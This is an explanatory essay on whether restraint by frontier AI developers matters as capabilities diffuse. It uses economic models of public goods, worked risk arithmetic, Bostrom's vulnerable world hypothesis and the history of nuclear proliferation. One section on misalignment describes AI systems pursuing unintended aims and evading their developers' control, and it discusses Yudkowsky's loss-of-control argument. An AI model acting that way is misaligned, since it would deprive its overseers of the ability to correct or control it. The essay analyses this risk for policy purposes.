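# Whether Caution by Leading AI Developers Is Enough as Frontier Capability Spreads

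## Why one careful developer may not be enough

A company that builds an AI system and judges it too dangerous can delay it, restrict it to a few users or never release it. This protects the public from that system, but it does not stop another company or a government from later building an equally capable one and handling it less carefully. The value of the leading developers' caution therefore depends on how many others reach the same capability, how soon they do, and whether anyone uses the time before then to prepare.

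The *frontier* means the most capable AI systems at a given date, together with the few developers that build them. A *follower* is a developer that reaches a given capability after the frontier has. The time between the two is the *lead*, or the *lag* from the follower's side. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from the first developers to many. A *closed model* runs only on its developer's service, where the developer can apply *safeguards* such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) are publicly available.

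The *danger threshold* is the level of capability at which a system could cause a catastrophe. Developers use versions of this idea in their own safety policies. METR (2025), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, looked for shared components in twelve developers' policies, starting with capability thresholds, the levels at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new protections. Google DeepMind calls these Critical Capability Levels, as the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains.

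Followers reach a given capability largely because it gets cheaper. Training a model takes *compute*, or calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use two functions to relate investment to performance. Hardware price performance, f_h, turns an investment of i dollars into a number of operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns those operations into performance p, so p = f_a(f_h(i)). As both functions improve from year to year, a fixed level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a fixed budget buys more performance (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

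In this model, the biggest spenders usually discover a dangerous capability first. They then find newer ones while developers with smaller budgets gain the old one. There are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of the language model GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues warn that such specialized biological tools could help in making weapons. A leader's advantage also shrinks where performance approaches a ceiling. A follower does not need to train a model if the leader publishes its own model's parameters or someone steals them.

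### Misuse and misalignment

Diffusion affects misuse and misalignment differently. In misuse, the system works and follows instructions, but a person uses it for harm, such as breaking into a network or designing a pathogen. The risk therefore depends on who has access and through which safeguards. Outside criminals can't use a model that a careful company keeps internal, but if another developer releases the weights of an equally capable model, all of them can use it permanently. Defense is still possible, because the leading developer's stronger model may find a weakness before weaker models can exploit it.

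A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and may evade their control. This requires no malicious user and no release, so an accident can happen in the first developer's own laboratory, before the capability spreads. Each further developer that trains a system of the same level adds another chance of the same failure. Defense is also less reliable, because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, if advanced models are difficult to control, they are difficult to use as protection. Even if a leader correctly recognizes a model as uncontrollable and shelves it, cheaper training will still let others build one later.

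Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the starkest version of this argument in *AGI Ruin*, which is about artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities at or above the human level). He writes that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stops worldwide. He doesn't explain how he arrived at two years or five actors, and his conclusion also depends on his belief that nearly anyone who builds such a system with present methods will lose control of it. A reader who thinks alignment is difficult but achievable can accept that the capability will spread without accepting that doom is nearly certain. That reader would need to estimate how many developers will follow the leader and how careless they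 will be.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Economists have a vocabulary for this. Safety from a worldwide catastrophe is a public good: everyone enjoys it, including those who did nothing to provide it. The usual assumption was that individual contributions to such a good simply add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer set two other rules beside the sum, and Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all of them with a walled city:

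- **Sum.** The strength of the wall depends on the builders' total work: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ.
- **Weakest link.** The wall protects only as well as its lowest point: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ).
- **Best shot.** The city has several walls and only the highest matters: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ).

In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks retells Hirshleifer's own example of the weakest link, a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each landowner there builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone, so if one owner builds a three-meter dyke and his neighbor builds a one-meter dyke, the extra two meters are wasted.

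The weakest-link case offers some hope because nobody on Anarchia can free-ride on a neighbor's high dyke. Brooks reproduces a two-player version in which contributing costs 1 and each player receives 2 only if both contribute, for a net gain of 1 each. A lone contributor loses 1, and if neither contributes, both get 0. Joint effort and joint neglect are both stable, so the players need confidence in each other. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that confirmed the theoretical prediction that free riding is least under the weakest link and greatest under best shot.

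That comfort depends on the players caring roughly equally. Varian shows that in the weakest-link case, reliability is set by the effort of whoever has the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Adding identical agents therefore changes nothing, but when agents' costs differ, each new one may have a lower ratio than all the others, so reliability falls as the group grows. On this account, a crowd of followers is dangerous because some of them will care less or find safety more expensive, not because of their number alone.

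Preventing an AI catastrophe looks like a weakest-link problem, since one developer's failure is enough to cause it, however careful the others are. A strict weakest-link model, in which only the least careful developer matters, overstates the case a little, because a second careless developer adds to the danger from the first. In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) use a softer "weaker-link" category, in which the smallest contribution counts most but the others also count, and they place even dike building there.

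Defense can be a best-shot problem, since one laboratory that finds and repairs a software flaw, or develops a vaccine, may protect everybody. But a repair protects only the systems whose owners install it, so a best-shot discovery can end in a weakest-link rollout. Owners can also protect themselves separately. Brooks objects to Hirshleifer's story on these grounds, pointing out that an owner can build a dyke around all of his land. On a square island split between two people, this takes a dyke as long as three sides of the island, while protecting only his coast takes two. The full dyke costs half as much again, but his neighbor's neglect no longer matters. A bank can likewise harden its own network without waiting for every AI developer to behave. Protection of this kind is harder to find against an engineered pandemic. Pilz and colleagues single out biotechnology as a field that may favor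 attackers so heavily that even a superior model is little help to defenders.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind now both argue that the value of one developer's caution depends partly on what other developers do. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, on February 24, 2026. The earlier policy had committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new version describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, it says, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (April 2026), calls the safety of frontier models a global public good and says that some measures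 lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly.

These companies have an interest in the argument, since it gives each of them a reason to continue. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) starts from the same premise, that even perfect conduct by OpenAI might not prevent others from deploying dangerous capabilities, but concludes that the public cannot rely on self-regulation. It interprets OpenAI's attention to competitors as the company's own justification for tolerating more danger, and as a sign of a race to the bottom. The disagreement is about what follows from the premise, and some arithmetic helps clarify it.

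### A worked example

Suppose that developer i has a probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that every developer avoids one is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If a very careful leader has a yearly risk of 0.1% and each of ten followers has a yearly risk of 2%, then P = 1 − 0.999 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 18.4%. If the leader shuts down entirely, P falls only to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18.3%. These inputs are invented, so only the comparisons matter.

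| Situation | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Leader at 0.1%, ten followers at 2% | 18.4% |
| Leader removed | 18.3% |
| Leader as careless as the followers (2%) | 19.9% |
| Leader's system far more dangerous (5%) | 22.4% |
| Each follower's risk halved to 1% | 9.7% |
| Twenty followers at 2% | 33.3% |
| Ten followers who all fail together or not at all | 2.1% |

If a very careful leader shuts down, the total risk falls by a tenth of a percentage point. If it instead relaxes to the followers' standard, the risk rises by about one and a half points, as much as any other developer adds by being careless. In this example, the leader has reason to stay careful even if others will build the technology anyway. The example also suggests that if the leader could halve the followers' risk, by sharing safety methods or supporting rules that bind everyone, it would do far more good that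 way than by quitting.

The result rests on four assumptions, and each could fail.

The total assumes that the ten followers fail independently. If they all run copies of one open-weight model with the same flaw, either all of them fail or none do, and the total drops to near 2%. But a rush by one developer may also push others to take fewer precautions, which raises the individual probabilities.

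The example assumes that every developer is about equally far past the danger threshold. But the leader is ahead by definition, and its newest system may carry risks that no follower's system yet has. If the leader's risk is 5%, it becomes the largest single source of danger, and its restraint lowers the total risk by about four percentage points.

The followers' 2% doesn't account for what defenders do. If the leader's model helps fix vulnerabilities that the followers' models would exploit, the leader could lower the total more by continuing to work than by stopping.

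The assumption of *a fixed number of actors* leaves out timing, since ten followers do not all appear on the first day. They may take months or decades, and some may never appear. The leader's own choices may speed up or slow down their arrival, and the size of that effect also determines whether a pause at the frontier gains any time. The history of nuclear weapons and the AI releases since 2019 test all four assumptions.

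### When every developer means well

Carelessness is not the only thing that grows with numbers. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider N agents who all want the common good, any one of whom can take some irreversible step. Each estimates the value of the step with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate comes out positive. If the step is in fact harmful and p is the chance that one agent misjudges it, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The form is the same as before, though p now measures honest error. When the true value lies one standard deviation of error below zero, each agent gets it wrong about 16% of the time. With four agents the chance that someone acts is already about one half, and with eleven it is about 85%. (Bostrom's separate vulnerable-world hypothesis, that some technologies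 would bring ruin by default, draws on the same pressure of numbers.)

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that even purely altruistic AI companies would be subject to the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which an agent in this position should act less readily than its own estimate suggests, for instance by deferring to a vote among all those able to act. They also show that the curse works in reverse when any one party can spoil a joint effort, as any one developer could spoil an agreement among all developers to hold back.

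They admit that history gives the principle mixed support, since dissidents acting alone have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues, for example, would probably have voted against his leaking the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. A reply entitled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that admission. AI developers are also unlikely to err independently, because they read much of the same research and run similar tests, so eleven companies may make rather fewer than eleven independent judgments.

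How far any of this describes real technologies is a matter of record, and the same four questions apply to each case from the atomic bomb to the pauses of 2026:

1. What did the leader hold back, or lead in?
2. How long was it until others had it?
3. What did developers, governments and defenders do in the meantime?
4. What harm followed, and who caused it?

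## The vulnerable world hypothesis

The worked example above assumed that a dangerous capability exists and that many developers will reach it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked more generally whether some technological discovery could be so destructive, and so easy to repeat, that no amount of care by its inventor would protect everyone else.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

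### "Easy nukes"

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed that Lord Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

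Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but he can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and each explanation spreads the secret further. If he convinces the US government to ban nuclear physics research, students shut out of their field speculate about the reason, some work it out, and a few tell their friends or publish in protest. Scientists abroad make the discovery independently. The government can confiscate glass and batteries, but scraps remain everywhere. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities and the survivors live under strict surveillance without electricity or glass. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

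Szilard behaves as carefully as an inventor could, and all he gains is time.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make civilization's devastation "extremely likely", unless it has first moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the share of the world's population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined.

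The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. It has three features:

1. Preventive policing is limited. States can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
2. Global governance is limited. No reliable mechanism gets states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
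3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The hypothesis therefore doesn't predict doom. A civilization that changed enough of these features could draw a black ball and survive.

### Four types of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it. Ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilization.

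In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, each superpower could rely on its missile submarines to retaliate after an attack. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have escaped mostly unharmed, and the fear of being struck first could have been enough to start a war.

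In a Type-2b vulnerability, the damage comes from a great many people who each do a little, rather than from such a powerful actor. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming" in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the combined emissions of many drivers and factories heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of three.

A Type-0 vulnerability is an accident that nobody foresees. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment starts converting ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists calculate that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. The Manhattan Project had earlier relied on a correct calculation that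 a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

Bostrom reserves Type-0 for bad luck. If a developer knowingly takes a risk because a rival might otherwise get there first, Bostrom classifies the case as Type-2a, since better coordination would have prevented it. His real-world example is a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to somebody who will take greater risks.

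### Four possible responses

Bostrom considers restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance.

Bostrom sees little promise in a general halt to technology. He argues that it would require nearly everyone in the world to stop inventing, and that the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He finds narrower restraint more sensible, such as avoiding research on laser isotope separation, which might let a smaller plant enrich uranium. He also recommends *differential technological development*, or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if every possible technology will eventually be invented, it is better for protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones. But this doesn't solve cases in which protection remains much harder than destruction.

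Changing motives helps less than one might expect. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take. A new technology might let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and he treats each power of ten in between as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten (log₁₀ 2). This prevents a catastrophe in about 10% of cases if the number required could lie anywhere across three powers of ten, and in about 5% if it could lie anywhere across six.

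That leaves policing and governance. Bostrom describes a policing system with deliberately Orwellian names, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software screens the recordings and alerts "freedom officers", who can send a drone or a police unit. At $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Policing is his main answer to Type-1, but it does little about Type-2a, where states are the danger and only effective global governance would help. Some cases need both, because if one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single state that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone. This is the weakest-link problem again.

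Effective preventive policing and global governance would take years or decades to build, while a black ball might come with only hours or days of warning. Bostrom therefore discusses building surveillance capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused.

### What one careful inventor can achieve

Bostrom writes that unilateral caution may not help much against Type-2a vulnerabilities and does essentially nothing against Type-1 or Type-2b. It can help against Type-0, where the first developer might avoid the accident, but only if less careful developers don't soon get the same technology, or if something else has made the world safe by the time they do.

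Bostrom argues that restraint can still matter. To the researcher who says "if I don't develop it, somebody else will", he replies that work which doesn't change the date of a discovery is wasted effort. If the work would bring the discovery forward, then holding back delays it. Even a month's delay could matter when a technology adds to the risk every month until defenses are ready.

A hypothetical example shows when withholding a technology helps. Suppose a technology, once available, has a 1% chance per month of causing a catastrophe until defenders finish a protection 24 months from now. If the inventor releases it today, the total risk is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21.4%. If the inventor withholds it for a year and nobody else finds it, the risk is 11.4%. If somebody else finds and releases it after three months, the risk is 19.0%, which removes most of the benefit. If defenders start their 24 months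 of work only once the technology appears, a year's delay postpones the risk but leaves it at 21.4%. Caution by one inventor helps only while rediscovery is slow, and it reduces the total risk only if defenders use the time.

Bostrom judges past efforts at scientific secrecy half-hearted and ineffectual, but he points out that a fully successful one might leave no public record. Before the Manhattan Project, the real Szilard persuaded some physicists not to publish on fission, but others wanted to publish or considered openness sacred. More recently, a dispute over whether to withhold the results of bird flu research may have drawn more attention to them.

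### A hypothesis without a probability

The hypothesis has no date or probability attached. A century without a black ball wouldn't refute it, since the next century could bring one. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also says that the strength of its case for surveillance and governance is roughly proportional to its probability. A reader who thinks the hypothesis is 1% likely to be true should therefore disagree a great deal about policy with one who thinks it is 50% likely, and the paper offers no way to decide between their estimates.

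Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, agrees that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual sense. He contrasts it with a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He still takes the danger seriously, and imagines a planet to show how it could stay hidden. The air is carbon dioxide, which smothers fire, and the sand is magnesium under a thin coat of oxide. The inhabitants might never see a flame until a chemist made some oxygen and a hot enough spark. The magnesium would then burn, break down the carbon dioxide for more oxygen, and spread the fire across the planet. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations to check that this would happen.

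He also considers the argument that if destruction were that easy, it would already have happened by accident. He replies that only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of matter arises by chance, whereas people who understand the science can search for the dangerous ones. This makes a black ball conceivable but does not show how likely one is.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to the urn metaphor because invention isn't a random draw. He argues that engineers build each technology in steps from existing ones. He proposes mapping the space of possible technologies so that society can locate the black balls and avoid them. He compares this to how a good mechanic knows which groups of parts do what without memorizing every part of a car. Bostrom had already qualified the metaphor by suggesting that a ball's texture might hint at its color. The larger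 difficulty is that a map of catastrophic technologies would also be useful to anyone who wanted such a technology. Its makers would have to keep it secret, as Szilard had to do with his discovery in the thought experiment.

### Surveillance as a danger in itself

Bostrom concedes that a system able to stop every would-be mass murderer could also stop every dissident. He writes that such powers could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might end political progress for good. He calls a surveillance system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". He replies that designers could require several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and that a well-intentioned project begun in calm times might preempt a worse one begun in a crisis. He claims only that the hypothesis supplies one reason for surveillance, without judging whether it outweighs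 other reasons. Maxwell Tabarrok, who criticizes the proposal in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, accepts that Bostrom claims only this much but still thinks the claim is wrong.

Ćirković adds that surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to catch. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković infers that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, but a novel is weak evidence for that. The effect would also be modest by Bostrom's reasoning. If halving the residual removes only 5% or 10% of the risk, doubling it should add a similarly small amount. The prospect of permanent tyranny is a more serious objection to surveillance.

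Nielsen suspects there are other solutions, but he asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it detects catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He prefers this goal to provably safe AI, which he thinks works only if those who build superintelligence are good actors. He leaves the design to future work.

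### Cheap attack and cheap defense

Easier destruction may not matter if protection becomes easier just as fast. Nielsen argues for the premise of this objection, that a technology's destructive power depends on its surroundings. Fire is much easier to handle in a society with fire-retardant materials, firefighters and safety laws, and whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it meets.

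Bostrom can accept all of this, since in his account a vulnerability closes once protection becomes reasonably affordable. He doubts that protection will always become affordable, and thinks this may be impossible for nuclear weapons. Somebody also has to pay for the protection before an attack. Nielsen observes that markets undersupply safety because much of it is a public good, and he considers taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, including an "AI danger tax". Whether defense keeps up has to be judged separately for each technology, and neither author claims a general answer.

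### Fragile worlds

Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that civilization could collapse even without a black ball. New technologies tend to be built for efficiency over resilience and to depend on one another. If a system needs all of its components and they fail independently, its chance of failure follows the same formula as the chance of a catastrophe among many developers. A system with a hundred essential components, each with a 1% chance of failing, has a 63% chance of failing. These dependencies are also hard to see. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down.

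Manheim hypothesizes that if development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. Firms won't invest enough to prevent this, because a firm that fails doesn't bear the losses it causes elsewhere. Moderate investment could make things worse, since rarer failures let systems grow more complex before anyone notices the danger.

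Manheim says the hypothesis would fail if new technologies came to favor robustness, if abundance made backups cheap, or if engineers learned to foresee failures. Computer networks are already resilient because their designers planned for it. He presents fragility as a fifth kind of vulnerable world, though it closely resembles Type-2b, in which many actors each add a little to a shared danger. He agrees with Bostrom that restricting technology and governing it globally would help. Policing and better motives would not help, because nobody has to intend any harm. A careful inventor can't do much either, because no single invention is dangerous enough to withhold.

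## Nuclear weapons: forecast spread and actual spread

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month. It then kept the technology secret, even from Britain, which had helped develop it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952. By the early 1960s, many American officials and scholars expected ten or twenty more countries to follow within a few decades. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The worked example above assumed that a leader will have many followers, but nuclear weapons spread to far fewer countries than the experts predicted.

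### What the forecasters expected

The best-known forecast comes from President Kennedy (1963). In *The President's News Conference* of March 21, a reporter asked whether he still hoped for a nuclear test ban treaty. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that without one there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25. These totals included the existing four and applied only if the talks failed, but later accounts often leave out one or both points.

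The warning drew on a secret memorandum that Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had sent Kennedy in February. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reproduces its table of 19 countries. McNamara thought that eight more states (China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel) might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, bringing the total to twelve. He expected many others to follow soon afterwards because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five. Kennedy's higher numbers presumably include those later arrivals.

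McNamara also rated how much each country wanted the bomb. For the countries whose time to a first test he could estimate, his ratings compare with the outcomes as follows (France had already tested):

| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Built weapons by about 1967, never declared them |
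| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | No weapons |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | No weapons |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | No weapons |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | No weapons |
| Brazil | Over 10 | Low | No weapons |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | No weapons |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | No weapons |

Motivation predicted the outcome better than technical ability did. Canada could have tested a bomb sooner than any country except China but never built one. India is the main exception, though McNamara had noted that its low motivation might change if China got the bomb.

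US intelligence agencies were already less alarmed than the president. In the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), completed that June, they named eight countries that could build nuclear weapons within a decade. They believed that only China had started and that Israel would probably try, and they expected no widespread proliferation in that time. Lavoy, working from a censored copy, presumed that these were the eight countries on McNamara's list, but the version the CIA released in 2026 lists Canada and Italy instead of Australia and South Africa.

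*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a Brookings Institution survey of sixty years of forecasts, found that independent experts were usually more pessimistic than the government. In 1960 the National Planning Association, a private research group, judged that twelve countries could each produce two to four plutonium weapons within five years. Leonard Beaton, a British analyst, was fairly optimistic in 1962 but wrote in 1966 that there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995. Denis Healey, a future British defense minister, claimed in 1960 that every country able to build the bomb had done so. Canada had not, though Beaton reckoned it had been able to since 1957.

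### How many countries got the bomb

| End of year | Change since the previous row | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | United States, Soviet Union | 2 |
| 1959 | Britain | 3 |
| 1969 | France, China, Israel | 6 |
| 1979 | India | 7 |
| 1989 | South Africa, Pakistan | 9 |
| 1999 | South Africa disarmed | 8 |
| 2009 | North Korea | 9 |
| 2019 | None | 9 |

Dates for undeclared programs are approximate. India tested a device in 1974 but took many more years to turn it into a usable weapon. The table leaves out Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and returned them all to Russia by 1996. Kennedy feared there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, but there were six in 1970 and seven in 1975.

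Yusuf finds that every country that eventually built the bomb had appeared on the forecasters' lists, but that the forecasters often got the dates wrong. American analysts underestimated Soviet progress. They thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and repeated this in a report circulated five days before the test in August 1949. They also expected China's first device to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. They expected India to move faster than it did. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) includes an estimate from October 1964, days after China's first test, that gave better than even odds of an Indian decision to develop weapons within a few years, but India took almost ten. The analysts still expected no widespread proliferation over the next decade, according to the History and Public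 Policy Program's summary of that estimate.

A leader that relied on these forecasts would have overestimated how many others would follow, but expected its most determined rival about four years later than it arrived.

### Why so few countries built it

A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes large industrial plants. In 1963 the CIA put the cost of a minimal program, making one or two small weapons a year, at $140–180 million up to the first test and $20–30 million a year after that. A program making 15 to 30 weapons a year would cost $600–700 million before the first test. France had already spent about $2.5 billion on its whole nuclear effort. The plants are also hard to hide. Analysts spotted a Chinese reactor in aerial photographs before China's first nuclear test, although they underestimated how far its uranium work had progressed.

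This obstacle explains why no private group has built a bomb and why the world never faced the "easy nukes" of Bostrom's thought experiment, but not why the forecasts were too high. McNamara and the intelligence agencies already knew what a program cost, and they worried most about countries that could afford one.

Alliances also explain part of the forecasting error. Canada, Italy, West Germany and Japan had American protection, so they had less need for their own weapons. According to the 1963 estimate, German interest would rise if West Germans came to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. But Britain and France had the same protection and built bombs anyway, partly for prestige and independence. Sweden belonged to no alliance and, according to the National Security Archive, ran a covert weapons research program in the 1950s and 1960s. Public opinion turned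 against the bomb during that time, and Sweden never built one.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The intelligence agencies had predicted in 1963 that such a treaty would strengthen domestic opponents of the bomb and discourage even states that didn't sign. That effect is hard to measure, because countries that didn't want the bomb were also the most likely to join. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. If Iran defected, it would be only the second state to do so in the treaty's history, according to an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences.

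Inspections have a mixed record. Iraq ran a secret weapons program while it was a member in good standing, and inspectors uncovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Suppliers can also lose control of what they have sold, as happened with India, which had a reactor from Canada. According to the 1963 estimate, if India replaced the heavy water supplied by the United States with its own, it could escape the conditions attached and make plutonium for weapons. In 1974, India tested a device made with plutonium from that reactor.

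Governments have used force and sanctions against only a few programs. Lavoy recounts that American officials considered bombing China's nuclear sites and proposed a joint attack to the Soviet Union, which refused. The American officials decided that a Chinese bomb didn't justify the risk. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by putting more effort into enriching uranium in secret. In the 1970s, American pressure stopped programs in South Korea and Taiwan, but both countries depended on the United States for their defense. Pakistan depended on it less and continued its program.

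Most of the countries on the lists didn't want the bomb enough to build it. Walt Rostow's *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (November 1964) advised the US government to study what drove each country's decision and act on that directly. By 1985, Lavoy reports, American intelligence analysts had concluded that the incentives for developing countries to get the bomb had "not been as strong as once thought". They also credited the treaty system and the superpowers' joint efforts with increasing the drawbacks of getting it. The political scientist John Mueller puts more weight on the weapons' limited appeal and credits controls with only "modest success".

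Lack of interest partly overlaps with the other causes, since an alliance or a treaty works partly by making the bomb less attractive. But it comes closest to explaining the error in the forecasts. Yusuf similarly argues that forecasters before 1964 concentrated on technology and paid too little attention to intent.

### South Africa gives up its weapons

South Africa studied "peaceful" nuclear explosions in the 1960s and, by Lavoy's account, began a crash weapons program in 1973. American analysts had judged in 1966 that it would want the bomb but would need substantial outside help to get it. South African engineers instead developed their own way of enriching uranium, and the country built six weapons that aircraft could deliver.

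By the end of the 1980s, the South African government had less use for its nuclear weapons. A settlement signed in 1988 provided for Cuban troops to leave Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, wanted to end South Africa's isolation. He may also have preferred not to leave nuclear weapons to a future government led by the African National Congress. He ended the program, and technicians took the weapons apart and melted down the uranium. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the program to the public in 1993.

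Inspectors could then compare the remaining uranium with the enrichment plant's operating records and check that little was missing. The decision was reversible because the danger lay in six devices and a known quantity of uranium, and nobody had made copies of the devices.

### Pakistan builds a bomb despite controls

State Department analysts predicted Pakistan's behavior well. In 1965, according to the National Security Archive, they wrote that Pakistan would probably seek nuclear weapons if India did, and would turn to China for help. Pakistan's leaders decided to pursue the bomb in 1972, after losing a war to India, and India's test in 1974 made the effort more urgent.

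Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He had access to its centrifuge designs and learned who supplied the parts. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 and soon ran the country's enrichment program. Export rules restricted complete centrifuges more tightly than their components, so Pakistan bought the components separately, often through front companies. When governments tightened the rules, Pakistan's buyers found other suppliers. China is widely reported to have given Pakistan a bomb design.

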